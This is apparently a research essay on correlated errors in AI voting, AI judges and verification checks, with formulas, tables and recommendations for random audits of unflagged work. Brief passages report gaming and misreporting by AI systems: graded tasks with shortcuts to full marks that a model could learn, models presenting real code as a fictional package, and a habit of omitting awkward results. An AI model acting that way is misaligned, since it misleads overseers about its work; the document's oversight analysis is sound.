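Two programs can still be useful when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two separately written flap programs ran on different computers, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The pilots could land safely without it, so nobody had to work out which program was right. Comparing outputs this way, instead of voting, fails only when both programs make matching mistakes. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are trying such schemes again now that AI has made extra versions easy to produce. But versions written by a single model have much more in common than programs written by 27 students.

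### The effective number of votes

A short calculation shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra voters. Suppose *n* voters each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n*−1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

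With *m* independent voters, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

*Hidden Clones* (2026), which applies the formula to models that read images, credits it to Kish, who published it in 1965. Here are some values:

| Correlation *r* | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
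| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of voters never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between votes, however many voters there are. At a correlation of 0.5, ten votes count as about 1.8 and a million count as about 2.

The formula also works for repeated samples from one model, with the failure correlation ρ in place of *r*. Sediqin and colleagues found a ρ of about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long professional tasks, so ten runs per task would count as about 1.25 independent runs. This correlation comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also explains.

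Different models can also make correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Two samples from one model, measured against that model's own average for the question, had a correlation close to zero, as independent draws should. But the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates, each from a different model, would be worth only 1.65 independent estimates. Errors were not clearly more similar among models from the same family than among the rest.

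*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Five open models, each with two styles of prompt, made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as 3.5 effective votes. Three much stronger judges from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 effective votes. Mistakes in the answer key could also matter here, because these judges made so few errors that a handful of wrong labels would account for a sizeable share of them.

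Counting such votes as independent can make a weak result look solid. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 comparisons and tested in each set whether the ten judges preferred one group of answers to another. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each comparison once.

Varying the instructions is an easier way to seek variety than using different models. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), researchers gave each attempt at a competition problem its own strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. They hoped this would reduce the correlation and improve the vote, but it didn't help. On their main set of questions, Hossain and colleagues likewise found that judges prompted in the same style shared no more errors than judges prompted in different styles.

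### What the formula leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how precisely a group's average error rate can be estimated, not how often its majority is right. The two models from the section on recurrent failure both have an error rate of 20% and ρ = 0.25, so the formula gives them the same effective number of votes. One is wrong 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. If there are two possible answers, its majority answer is always right with enough samples. The other always fails on one task in 17, so its majority is wrong on about 6% of tasks.

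Adding weak but different voters can raise the effective number of votes without improving the decision. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open judges shared few errors, and a panel of eleven that mixed them had 3.8 effective votes. The panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong judges, with only 1.4 effective votes, were right 93.3% of the time. The vote of those three was hardly more accurate than one of them alone, which averaged about 92%.

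Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, included correlations between voters' errors in a model of committees. Using 174,384 votes by 28 language models, they estimated the model on half the questions and predicted the committees' losses on the other half. The model that included shared errors explained 97% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84% for one that assumed independent errors. In the simplest version of their theory, shared errors also leave a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot remove.

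### Habits that grading rewards

A model may repeat a fault because similar work earned a high score in training. There is indirect evidence for this from automated task building. Huang and colleagues had an AI system build test tasks with scripts to grade them, and had a second system review the results. In 565 of 1,451 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that would earn full marks without the intended work. In 323, the script didn't measure what the task asked for. Tasks with such faults were rejected, but a model trained on them could learn to take the shortcut every time, and so could other models trained on similar tasks.

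The overseer has to judge the work by a different standard to expose a habit like this. For example, grading only clarity and structure will never reveal a habit of leaving out awkward results, but comparing the report with the raw data might.

An AI judge used to apply a new standard may have the same preferences as the model it judges. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

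Kim and colleagues show how this can happen when a judge only compares an answer with its own. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Research also involves choices that have no answer key, such as which project to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

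The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks. With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

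Some of these errors appear to be systematic. When two proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs written for different questions. A judge with such a preference would mostly give the same verdict if asked ten times. If it picked the worse proposal more often than not on some kind of question, a vote among its samples would usually increase its error rate on those questions.

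A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, since the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used few tokens and no web search. More effort might well improve both. But experts disagree on about a quarter of clear cases, so an overseer who relies on one of them will sometimes reject the better project.

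### When the check itself is wrong

Checks have recurring mistakes too. For Churilov's first results, the check used lists of package names from 2025, so it counted packages published after the lists were made as invented. It also counted correct code as wrong when a package is installed under one name and imported under another. Rerunning the check would have reproduced all of these false alarms.

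Looking the names up in the live registries and correcting for the double names lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The number of invented names shared by all five models fell from 127 in earlier versions of the paper to 104. Djire and colleagues found a similar fault in other evaluations, which counted modules that come with a programming language as inventions because no registry lists them. This inflated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

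Even a lookup in the live registry doesn't show what the code does. In about 18% of the baseless answers to requests for fictional packages and features, the models in the study by Dasu and colleagues wrote working code with real components and presented it as the fictional package or feature. Looking up the installed packages would reveal nothing wrong, so someone would have to run the code and test whether it has the promised effect.

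If a model chooses a statistical test and then checks that choice, the same misconception can affect both steps. A more independent check is to simulate data in which the treatment has no effect and count how often the analysis finds one. At the usual 5% threshold, a suitable test should find an effect about 5% of the time, while a test that treats repeated measurements of one patient as separate patients may find one far more often. The simulation exposes this error only if it includes repeated measurements like those in the real data, so someone still has to anticipate the problem.

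### Choosing a check, and checking work that raised no flag

The table matches each cause with a change that can expose it:

| Cause of the mistake | Change that can expose it | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky draw | Another sample | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Ambiguous wording or a false premise | New wording, no premise, or sibling tasks | Mistakes the model makes however the task is put |
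| Something the model has learned | Another model, preferably quite different | Misconceptions common to both |
| A habit that grading rewards | A different standard of success | Faults that the new standard also rewards |
| A faulty check | A test against the outside world | Anything the test doesn't measure |

The checks differ greatly in how much compute and labor they need, and expert time is the scarcest of these resources. Churilov checked about 2,500 names twice in under three hours of automatic requests. Rewording a prompt or asking another model takes about as much compute as drawing another sample, but sibling tasks take much more. The agents that Huang and colleagues compared averaged between 112,000 and 3.5 million input tokens per run. At those rates, three attempts at each of three siblings would take from one million to 31 million tokens, and the tasks would also have to be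 built and checked.

It makes sense to run quick factual lookups on everything and to reserve siblings and experts for mistakes that matter or recur. But this plan depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If every sample, model and check accepts the wrong statistical test, nothing will prompt a closer look.

The remedy is to have someone examine a random sample of the unflagged work. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports and the checks flag 100 of them, 40 of which are faulty. If an expert reads 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 9 faulty ones, about 90 of the 900 are probably faulty. The checks then caught 40 of about 130 faulty reports, a detection rate of about 31%. With so few readings, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 45%. All the earlier calculations about replacement depend on this rate, and nobody can estimate it from flagged work alone.

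Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For research, the trusted examples have to keep coming from current work, because new models and tasks bring new mistakes. The expert also shouldn't see the AI's verdict first, since it could influence their reading.

Random checks are poor at finding rare faults. If one report in a thousand contains a particular error, a check of 90 reports will miss it more than nine times out of ten. Random checks are much better at finding the recurring mistakes that resampling leaves in place. If a tenth of the reports analyse repeated measurements, and 95% of those use the wrong test, thirty randomly chosen reports will include at least one with this mistake about 95% of the time. A reader who knows enough statistics could recognise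 the mistake from one example.
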